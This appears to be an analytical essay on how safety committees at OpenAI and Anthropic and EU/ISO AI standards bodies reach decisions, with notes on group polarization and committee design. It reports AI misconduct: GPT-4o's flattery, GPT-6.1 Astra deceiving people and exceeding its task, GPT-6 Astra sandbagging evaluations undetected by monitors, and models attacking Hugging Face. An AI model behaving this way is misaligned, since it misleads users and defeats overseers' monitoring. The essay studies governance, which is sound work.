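OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but they largely agree about the new arrangement. Senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and all of them report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems. Constantin (2026) added in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but that no single team still had a complete overview.

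The change could help or hurt, depending on how well the teams work together. Specialists may find more problems in their own subjects, but some dangers span more than one. In an example from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that is good at hacking and can work for a long time on its own might get around the systems the company uses to monitor it, which would make every other risk harder to track. A cybersecurity team could know about the hacking while another team knew about the autonomy, and neither might see the combined danger.

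As in a hidden profile, each team would hold only part of the answer. Jain receives reports from all the subject leaders and could combine their information, but it is unclear whether one executive does this as reliably as a team that meets for the purpose. The comparison is an inference, because nobody has published what the team discussed before the change or what the subject leaders discuss now.

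### Dismissals and resignations

In October 2026, about a week after OpenAI fired them, Korbak and two colleagues wrote to the company's Safety Advisory Group, Safety and Security Committee and Mission Advisory Council. ABC News reported that OpenAI gave a "breach of trust" as its reason for firing them. The three former employees replied that they had acted within the scope of their jobs and the norms of the time.

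They denied leaking a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during an investigation into an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face. The letter says the company was still writing rules for that investigation as it went along. Mikita Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and described board members and senior executives as supportive. Jasmine Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email because the IT department had not removed her access to an executive's inbox, and said she reported it within minutes.

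Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, it lost people with unusually wide contacts. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's outside assessors. People with such contacts can tell colleagues what worries the rest of the field. The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside groups, because staff who are unsure of the limits will probably stay well inside them.

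Other departures were voluntary. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. He thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

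Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Miles Brundage had left OpenAI earlier, after concluding that no leading company was ready for artificial general intelligence, and partly because of limits on what he could publish. A former senior employee told the outlet that Aleksander Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. OpenAI later moved Mądry to other work.

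Departures shift a group's average view when they are one-sided, as these appear to be. But the public record exaggerates the pattern, because someone who quits over a company's recklessness has a reason to announce it, while someone who finds the company too slow can quietly join a competitor. It isn't clear from any of the accounts whether Coxon, Robinson or the three dismissed employees belonged to a body that reviewed releases. If they didn't, the average view on those committees stayed the same, though committee members may have had fewer worried colleagues to consult.

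Some people who worried about AI risk also stayed at these companies. The same newsletter reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent while judging current models low-risk. At OpenAI, 394 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition about the speed of AI development, according to Korbak and colleagues. The petition may be the closest thing to a public measure of opinion inside the company, but it is a poor substitute for private ratings because employees knew their managers could read the list.

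### The flattering model of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon found that it praised and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and has described the mistake in more detail than companies usually do.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that a model update had done well in automated tests and that the small group of users who tried it in an experiment had liked it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test that measured flattery. It released the update, giving the favorable results more weight than the testers' impression, and later admitted that this was wrong.

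This decision can be explained without group polarization. OpenAI described people weighing one kind of evidence against another, and they could have made the same mistake alone. The case also wasn't a hidden profile, because the company knew about the testers' unease before the launch.

However, one kind of evidence was easier to argue from than the other. "Users preferred it" was a clear claim backed by data, while testers who said "it feels off" could not provide proof if asked. Mock juries faced a similar imbalance when arguing for a large award was easier than arguing against one. In such a discussion, people with doubts might talk themselves out of them.

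Incentives may have contributed, because a company that sells a chatbot benefits when people like it. The best available evidence and the commercial interest both favored launching, so an observer can't tell from the decision alone how much each influenced it.

Dated ratings of the update could show whether discussion led the people responsible for the launch to discount the testers' warning. They would need to have rated the update before reading the testers' comments, after reading them, and after the meeting. If their confidence fell when they read the comments and recovered during the meeting without new evidence, the discussion probably made them more complacent. If the comments never reduced their confidence, each person had discounted the warning before anyone spoke. Records of what OpenAI did when testers loved an update that users disliked would also help. If it trusted the testers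 then, it had been selecting the evidence that supported a launch.

The Safety Advisory Group may have had no part in the decision, in which case a better group would not have prevented the mistake. The Preparedness Framework, then ten days old, covers new frontier models and updates with unexpectedly large capability gains. A change in personality did not obviously qualify. OpenAI had also just removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under the framework.

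Afterwards, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when it could not measure them perfectly and users liked the results. This changed the rule for approving launches but not the membership of the group that applies it.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI did withhold a model because of its behavior. GPT-6.1 Astra tended to deceive people and go beyond its task, and Ray adds that it did not check back for further directions. Withholding it probably hurt OpenAI commercially. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help. The model was therefore least trustworthy in the area that was meant to be its main selling point.

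A comparison of GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, favors new evidence as the explanation. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it published both good and bad results in its *Safety overview* (2026). In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But it was also harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade detection, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing.

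| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within its task | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Worse than its predecessors |
| Monitoring | Harder than for GPT-5.6 Sol | No comparable result reported |
| Decision in September 2026 | Release | Withhold |

Many of the same people probably made both decisions, which were less than four weeks apart. The test results had changed and so had the decision, as it should if evidence matters. OpenAI had already slowed its work in August, after the Hugging Face incident and early signs of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. A general mood of alarm explains the contrast less well, because OpenAI still released that model in September.

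During the same weeks, Coxon's resignation also drew public attention to AI risk, and Christiano's appointment altered the committee that reviews release decisions. Incentives can favor caution, especially under public scrutiny, and OpenAI's had shifted in that direction. It already had a new flagship model on sale, so it had less to lose by withholding another than it would have had a month before. A scandal over a deceptive model would also have done more damage after the attack on Hugging Face.

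Polarization may still have affected how firmly the company said no. Suppose five reviewers rate the model on a scale from −5 (certainly withhold) to +5 (certainly release).

| When they rate it | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Before they see the tests | +2 |
| After they read the tests alone | −2 |
| After they discuss the tests | −3 |

Here the tests account for most of the five-point change, and discussion moves the group one point further in the direction it already leaned after the tests. An observer who had only the first and last ratings would attribute the whole change to either the tests or the discussion. Even with the middle rating, the observer could not distinguish drift from learning.

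One such record would prove little, because a single group can move either way by chance. If both directions were equally likely, a committee would move toward its initial lean in five out of five independent decisions about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). OpenAI launched three GPT-6 models, including GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, and a company that releases models at this pace could collect useful evidence within a year. It would need to count similar decisions by similar groups, and not stop counting when the result looked good.

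Outside scientists mostly welcomed the decision but wanted to know more about it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford asked for "a way to determine how these decisions were made" and independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, agreed with withholding the model but said the public information did not show how likely it was to cause harm. Better test results would address Baronchelli's concern, but addressing Barez's would also require explaining how the people in the meeting used them.

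### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company's argument concerned what would happen if one developer paused to improve safety and others did not.

This was a decision about a rule rather than a particular model, so no test result could settle it. It depended on two predictions: how likely other companies were to follow a pause, and how much worse things would get if they didn't. Let *q* be the chance that rivals follow, *B* the benefit if they do, and *L* the loss if they race ahead. Pausing is worthwhile only if

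*qB* > (1 − *q*)*L*

which means that *q* must be greater than *L*/(*B* + *L*). If the benefit and the loss are equal, rivals must be more likely than not to follow. If the loss is four times the benefit, the chance must exceed 80 percent.

A company's staff are less likely to be neutral about *L* than about any of the other numbers. Employees who think the world is safer if their company leads will count falling behind as a large loss, and people who doubt this may never apply. If employees discuss *L* with each other, they may hear many reasons to think it is large and few to think it is small, so their views could become more extreme without any change in the evidence.

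This mechanism is plausible, but the public record doesn't show that it operated. Competition explains the decision more directly and is also the reason Anthropic gave. The company might also have learned by 2026 that rivals would not make matching promises, in which case a lower estimate of *q* would reflect new evidence rather than drift.

Under the 2025 policy, the board had to approve changes after consulting the trust, so the most useful evidence for choosing between these explanations would be what directors and trustees privately thought *q* and *L* were before they discussed the proposal. If the trustees, who own no shares, gave the same estimates as the executives, financial interest would look less important, though a shared background could still explain the agreement.

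OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what the other developer did, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. Competitive pressure still affects the decision, but OpenAI has to disclose part of its reasoning to people outside the group making the decision.

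By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reacting differently to similar worries. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some work and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, saw "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models. Anthropic replied that its commitment to safety had not changed and that its safeguards prevented the behavior that might require such a pause. Both statements served the companies that made them, since OpenAI could present its pause as responsible and Anthropic could present not pausing as a sign of better preparation.

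### Anthropic delays its next model

Three months later, Anthropic did put off the first stage of training for its next model, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said that no incident had prompted it and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment while smaller-scale research continued.

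Anthropic's leaders were evidently still willing to accept some unilateral restraint when they dropped the February commitment. They may have wanted to decide for themselves when to stop rather than be bound by a rule. That would make both decisions consistent, but it would also leave outsiders with less to hold the company to.

Incentives are a strong candidate explanation here because the delay required fairly little sacrifice. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. After an autumn of resignations and criticism, a visible pause might greatly improve the company's reputation while only slightly weakening its position in the race. But the small effect on dangerous capabilities doesn't prove that the delay was for show,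 since six weeks might be enough to fix specific security weaknesses.

New evidence is also a possible explanation, even without an incident. An engineer can discover a weak safeguard before anyone exploits it, and outside reviewers had criticized Anthropic's monitoring in October. The company's planning documents would help show which explanation is right. If engineers listed the necessary repairs and estimated that they would take six weeks, the evidence came first. If executives chose the six weeks and then asked what the engineers could do in that time, publicity or a compromise between executives is more likely.

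For this to be polarization toward alarm, the leaders would have to have been inclined to wait already, and discussion would have to have made them more so. Amodei's announcement gives the company's decision but not its leaders' earlier opinions. If they had all privately favored a six-week delay before they met, there was no polarization. If most had favored two weeks, the discussion moved them, and only a record of what they said could show whether a good argument was the reason.

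### METR reads Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers can test a company's judgment without knowing how its staff reached it. METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this conclusion was right.

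METR, however, thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic showed it but left out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

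Anthropic's staff and METR could therefore give the same low risk estimate today and disagree sharply about the next model. If safeguards keep the risk low, it may stay low in a more capable model with the same safeguards, but if the current model's limited ability keeps it low, the risk could rise as soon as the model improves. A committee would miss this disagreement if it recorded only its members' risk estimates and not their reasons.

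The weaker a test is, the less anyone should learn from a good result. Suppose reviewers initially put the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned at 10 percent, and the test always clears a safe model.

| Share of dangerous models the test misses | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 8.2% |

In the last row, the clean result barely changes the estimate. If a committee still finds it strongly reassuring, its members have either grown complacent or individually misjudged the test. These invented numbers illustrate why METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting much of the company's confidence in it.

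The review is evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument, not about polarization among its staff. An argument can be weak because the author was rushed, the scientific problem was hard, the company had an interest in releasing the model, or the people who discussed it already agreed. If Anthropic's reviewers had privately listed the same weaknesses before they met and the final report omitted them, the more likely cause would be the meeting or the company's incentives. If nobody had noticed the weaknesses, a shared blind spot would be more likely.

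METR's agreement also shouldn't count as a fully independent judgment, because its reviewers read evidence that Anthropic had produced, after Anthropic had published its conclusion. If the correlation between the two organizations' errors were 0.5, their two estimates would count as about 1.3 independent judgments. METR's criticisms are more informative than its agreement because they include points that Anthropic's public report left out.

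## What the record of AI standards bodies shows

Standards committees draw their members from competing companies, universities, public bodies and campaign groups, unlike the safety bodies inside AI companies. This mixture may help keep a committee from drifting in one direction, but how much it helps depends on who attends and how the committee decides that its members agree.

### From a working group to a national vote

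Two committees write the standards discussed here. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 writes international AI standards for ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards organizations. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, set up in 2021 by the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission approves one of these standards and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it can presume it complies with the parts of the Act the standard covers. Few companies will want to comply in another way, though they may.

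The Commission first asked for the AI Act standards in May 2023. Experts in a JTC 21 working group write a draft. In a stage called the Enquiry, the national standards bodies open the draft to public comment and vote on it. The working group normally revises the text in response. The national bodies then hold a Formal Vote on the final version, and CEN and CENELEC ratify it. SC 42's drafts also go through rounds of comments and national votes.

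Experts in a working group speak for themselves or their employers, but only national delegations vote. Each national body decides its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members. A view held by a third of the experts in every country can therefore receive no national votes.

The EU recognizes four organizations that represent small companies, consumers, workers and environmental interests. According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), they can join any working group as experts and any technical committee as observers. They cannot vote, but they can submit formal opinions, which voters see while a ballot is open.

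### What counts as consensus

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement in which no important part of the interests concerned sustains opposition on a substantial issue. The committee must also have tried to take everyone's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus need not be unanimous. The European standards bodies use the same definition.

Suppose 14 of 20 experts in a working group support a clause, four dislike it but will accept it, and two from consumer groups keep objecting.

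| Rule | Does the clause pass? |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Yes |
| Unanimity | No |
| Consensus | Only if the person running the group decides that the objection is not substantial, or that the objectors are not an important part of the interests concerned |

The convenor, who runs a working group, therefore has a lot of discretion. Persistence also matters more than it would in a majority vote, because someone who objects once and then misses the next three meetings has not sustained their opposition.

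ISO approves a draft international standard if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating countries are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries vote and nobody else does, it takes eight votes against to block a draft. ISO doesn't count abstentions or negative votes that come without technical reasons, so a country that thinks a standard is unfair has to give a technical reason for its vote against to count.

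### Who takes part

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, tried to reconstruct one for *Bias baked in* (2025), mainly by searching LinkedIn for people who described themselves as members. It found 143 people.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
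| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The count is incomplete, since the Commission told the campaigners that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, companies and consultancies could have made up anywhere from 39 to 68 percent of the committee, depending on who the 57 uncounted experts were. Consultants may also be more likely than civil servants to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn.

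However, according to the European Commission, a March 2025 survey by JTC 21 of its own experts found that civil society organizations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half. The Commission reported this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Two months before the survey, the Commission had acknowledged in writing that industry was still the majority.

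Both counts could be roughly right if they treat consultants differently. If the 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample had called themselves independent, companies would have made up 38 percent of the sample and everyone else 62 percent. Which label is fairer depends on who pays the consultants, and they don't have to declare that. The survey results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many experts answered or how the survey defined "independent". Nobody appears to have published an academic count of either committee.

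National committees decide how their countries vote on standards, and the membership figures that some publish are closer to the campaigners' count. Companies made up more than half of the French AI committee, researchers 18 percent and civil society 4 percent. In Britain, which still takes part in European standards work, two of 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 came from industry.

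Much less is known about SC 42. In January 2025 a Huawei executive chaired it, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. People who had worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that JTC 21 was more diverse and that large technology companies dominated SC 42. The latest general figures the campaign group could find on ISO's participants came from a 2004 study, in which industry and consultants made up half of them.

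The number of people on a committee also overstates how many separate opinions it contains. One expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to make very similar points, and then realizing that they all had "the same line manager". Under the formula for correlated judgments, seven people whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.1 independent judgments. A convenor who saw seven delegations agree could easily mistake their agreement for broad support.

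### Who can afford to stay

Experts usually pay their own travel and hotel costs, and companies or other employers pay membership fees to the national bodies. The time required is probably a greater burden than the money. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that taking part in meetings and combining colleagues' comments was a full-time job. Someone from another nonprofit needed nine months to get access to the documents. The workload is heavy enough that JTC 21 issued a health and safety paper on managing stress, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

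These costs favor people with a large stake. Suppose taking part costs €50,000 a year, and a strict clause would cost one company €1 million while saving 100,000 members of the public €20 each. The public would gain twice as much as the company lost, but only the company has enough at stake to send someone. In *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, White and Larsson (2025) also think opportunity costs help keep civil society out, and they want more academics to take part.

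EU grants fill part of the gap. They average about €1.37 million a year for the consumer organization ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, but they cover all of the two groups' standards work, from toys to machinery. A multinational can join the national body of every EU country where it has a branch.

Participation drops further when the writing starts. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people really followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Even a complete membership list would therefore be a poor guide to who shaped the text.

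The people most willing to bear the burden of taking part are employees with a commercial stake and campaigners with a strong cause. That burden may therefore mainly exclude people in the middle, such as an academic with moderate views and a heavy teaching load. A committee selected this way should divide into camps rather than polarize in one direction. This is an inference, because nobody has recorded what JTC 21's members thought before their meetings.

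Civil society also has more influence than you would expect from its numbers. Small Business Standards, one of the four recognized organizations, leads the working group responsible for the risk management and quality management standards. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. Campaigners told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were influencing working-group debates, but were less sure that they were affecting the votes.

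### Speeding up the European standards

By autumn 2025 the AI Act standards were badly late. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package at meetings on October 14–16, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments" before the Enquiry.

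The boards also removed the Formal Vote for drafts that the national bodies approve at the Enquiry. JTC 21 publishes these standards without first dealing with the comments, which it leaves for the next version. Two weeks earlier, the boards had postponed new projects that the Commission had not requested, ETUC reported.

Several of the key people involved opposed the change, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). CEN and CENELEC replied that every draft would still go through a public Enquiry, that they had consulted the four recognized organizations, and that JTC 21 had drawn the widest participation in the history of European AI standards. Consulting the organizations does not mean they agreed, and the participation figures describe the large committee rather than the small group that was now doing the drafting.

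The loss of the Formal Vote may matter more than the drafting group. Normally a national body can ask for a change, see how the working group responds, and vote against the final text if it is unhappy. Under the fast track, it has to vote before it sees the response to its comments. A country that mostly likes a draft but finds one clause too weak must either reject the whole standard or accept the clause for now.

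There are good reasons to use a drafting group. A hundred people are too many to draft text together, and if five people wrote most of it anyway, naming them as a group at least makes their role official. Companies also needed a standard to follow before the law's requirements took effect. The risk is that a small group chosen from the most active members shares more assumptions than the full committee does, and that colleagues who see a finished draft correct its wording without questioning its approach. Experiments on small groups make this plausible, but no published evidence shows that it happened in JTC 21.

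The first standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management systems that providers of high-risk AI need, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and that it became applicable on October 14, after the Commission listed it in the Official Journal.

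Most of the set was still unpublished. An undated fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists EN 18286 as published, but the risk management standard and the first part of the trustworthiness framework as still under development. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and the Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that October. The extra time weakens the argument for skipping stages on the remaining standards.

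### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU used a different method for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The AI Act left the details to a code of practice, and the Commission appointed independent chairs to write it, including computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake. Almost 1,000 organizations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions before drafting began.

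| | JTC 21 standards | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Experts in working groups, or since October 2025 a small drafting group for six standards | Independent chairs and vice-chairs |
| Who can comment | Members, then anyone at the Enquiry | A large pool of registered participants |
| Special access | Companies can join several national bodies | Model providers had separate workshops with the chairs |
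| Who must agree | Working group by consensus, then national bodies by vote | Nobody besides the chairs, but companies choose whether to sign |

Independent chairs can overrule a persistent objector, which a convenor seeking consensus can't easily do. But the chairs are also a small group, and if they shared a view of AI risk, they could move toward a more extreme position. The many comments they received might have limited this shift by supplying arguments they lacked.

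The workshops drew the most criticism. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reports that other participants could not attend them, and that Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl later argued that large technology companies had enjoyed structural advantages from early on. Bengio and another chair, Nuria Oliver, had presented the code as a way to make mostly non-European companies follow some basic rules and reduce risks that those companies were uniquely placed to address.

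Private meetings with providers can be useful, because only the providers know how they test their models. But the meetings also let providers make claims about cost or feasibility that nobody in the room can challenge. A chair could reason honestly from those one-sided claims and still reach a weaker position.

Because companies can refuse to sign a code, its chairs may also feel pressure to weaken it. Suppose a strict code would add 10 units of protection for each company that signed, and three of ten companies would sign it. A milder code would add 6 units per company, and eight would sign. The strict code would add 30 units in total and the milder one 48, so chairs who privately preferred the strict code might still write the milder one, even if their opinions had not drifted.

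An even narrower group might write a future set of standards. In September 2026, Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would work with other leading AI companies on voluntary standards, starting with how to monitor models for misaligned behavior. Lehane said these should complement mandatory rules rather than replace them. The companies know more about monitoring than anyone else, and all of them would have to pay to meet whatever standards they set.

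### Weak wording and vague wording

Weakness and vagueness are different faults in a standard and can have different causes, though critics often complain of them as if they were the same. A clause is weak if it requires little, and vague if readers cannot be sure what it requires.

Suppose a committee has to set a maximum error rate for a system that screens job applicants, and each of four groups of members would block any limit outside the range it accepts.

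| Members | Limits they would accept |
|---|---|
| Consumer groups | 2% or lower |
| Researchers | 1% to 5% |
| Small companies | 4% or higher |
| Large companies | 5% or higher |

All four groups can't agree on a number, but they could all accept the vague wording "an appropriate error rate". If the consumer groups can't afford to attend, the others can agree on exactly 5 percent, which is precise but lenient.

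If members share a relaxed view of the risk, the standards they write are likely to be lenient but may be specific. The need to avoid sustained opposition is likely to make standards vague on the points where members disagree most. Industry interest is likely to make them lenient where strictness is expensive, and precise where they match what large companies already do. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, described companies offering their internal policies as a starting point for drafts.

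Some evidence suggests that industry interests influence AI standards. An expert who worked on both committees said that international AI standards often contained recommendations instead of requirements because of lobbying by technology companies, for whom requirements are expensive. Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, agreed that many participants preferred best practice to enforceable requirements, but did not blame lobbying. He also said that standards organizations tend to prescribe a process rather than an outcome, which may have little to do with AI companies.

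White and Larsson also support compromise as an explanation, describing standards as the product of conflict between interests and saying that they do not inevitably serve a single cause. Some of the vagueness in standards, though, comes from the law. The AI Act requires the risk that remains in a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but leaves others to work out what that means.

The Commission discourages vague wording, because it checks whether a standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce its tests. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements. A committee that settles a dispute with a vague phrase may therefore only postpone the dispute until the Commission reads the text.

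### How one definition of risk changed

The definition of risk is the best documented case. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in a management standard are usually the organization's own. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, a company could weigh a risk to job applicants against the risk of missing a profitable opportunity.

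SC 42 used the ISO approach in ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization, published in December 2023. A Microsoft employee edited the standard and also became the editor of JTC 21's work on quality management. According to the expert who worked on both committees, American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt the standard. Other members objected, and the dispute delayed the start of work on a European standard by more than a year. The members eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the AI Act and changing the rest.

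The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, partly because of how it treated risk, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives May 2024 as the date of the AI Office's first warning that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fully match the Act.

All three explanations fit part of this history. The definition probably did not originate with an AI company, because ISO expects its standards on many subjects to use it. The expert said nobody at SC 42 had challenged it, which suggests a shared assumption. Commercial interest better explains the later push to bring the definition to Europe, since companies that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 would have had less to change. The line-by-line deal was a way to end sustained opposition.

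Mixed membership does not fully explain why the definition changed. Many experts sat on both committees, and the one who described the dispute said that "we" noticed the problem only when the standard had to support a law. Some of these experts had apparently accepted the definition at SC 42. A clear legal text, and a Commission that could reject the result, gave them a reason to re-examine it. Similarly, the makeup of panels of American judges mattered less when precedent was clear.

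This account depends heavily on one anonymous expert, although the Commission has confirmed that the two definitions differ. Nobody outside the process can trace a clause of EN 18286 in the same way. CEN-CENELEC's public draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), lists terms about management systems separately from terms about the AI Act. A line-by-line compromise might produce that separation, but the draft doesn't show who proposed each term or who objected.

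CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential, and their code of conduct restricts members from revealing who else took part. Even their internal platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs them. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission should insist on more openness. The Commission answered that disclosing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. It added that if the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups applied to them, they would exclude the companies whose knowledge the committees need.

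In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, concluded in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) that the Commission had not acted improperly and that it reviewed the finished standards meaningfully. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to open up their procedures. If these bodies published their minutes and participants' employers, researchers could trace who argued for a clause.

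## Which committee designs reduce drift

Suppose that before a safety committee meets, its seven members each write down the chance that a new model will cause serious harm. The company's rule is not to release a model if that chance is above 5 percent. After an hour of discussion, the members write down a second estimate.

| Member | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% |
| B | 2% | 1% |
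| C | 2% | 2% |
| D | 3% | 2% |
| E | 3% | 2% |
| F | 4% | 3% |
| G | 12% | 4% |
| Mean | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Median | 3% | 2% |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 3.4 points | 1.0 points |

G's initial estimate of 12 percent was the only one above the limit, and after an hour of discussion none were. G's change accounts for two-thirds of the total fall, but the other six estimates also fell, from an average of 2.5 percent to 1.8. The mean was under the limit from the start, so a committee that goes by its average would have approved the release either way. A committee that lets any member block a release would have refused it before the discussion and approved it afterwards.

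Each of these designs would change something about this meeting. Researchers have tested most of them on students, citizens or drug experts, so their effect on an AI committee is an inference.

### Writing estimates down first

The example already includes the easiest remedy, which is for every member to write down an estimate before anyone speaks. Members don't yet know their colleagues' views, so they can't adjust their estimates to match. The company can also use the written estimates to measure any later shift.

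*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) reports a repeat of Asch's experiment with the lines. Participants who wrote down their own answer before hearing the others gave in to the false majority much less often. Resisting the majority was wise there because they could see the right answer. On a release committee, a member who has written down an estimate may also resist a good argument. Members could reduce this risk by also writing down what evidence would change their minds.

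In the hidden-profile experiments, face-to-face groups did far better when members exchanged information before preferences. A chair can apply this by circulating the reasons from these notes before the meeting and withholding the numbers until members have discussed the facts.

No AI company appears to have described using private estimates, although making them takes little time. After an accident, a court could read a member's written estimate of 12 percent, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to dislike the practice and members a reason to misstate their figures.

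### Anonymous rounds

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces much of the discussion. Experts send their estimates and reasons to a coordinator, who returns an anonymous summary. The experts then revise their estimates and repeat the process for a few rounds. Members can learn from each other's reasons without knowing which ones came from the boss.

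Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed experiments on Delphi groups in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. The groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate judgments in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures. Many of the experiments used students and a simplified version of the method.

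Feedback that contains only numbers can also do harm. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students to estimate facts about geography and crime several times. When the students saw one another's estimates, their answers became more alike, but the group did not become more accurate.

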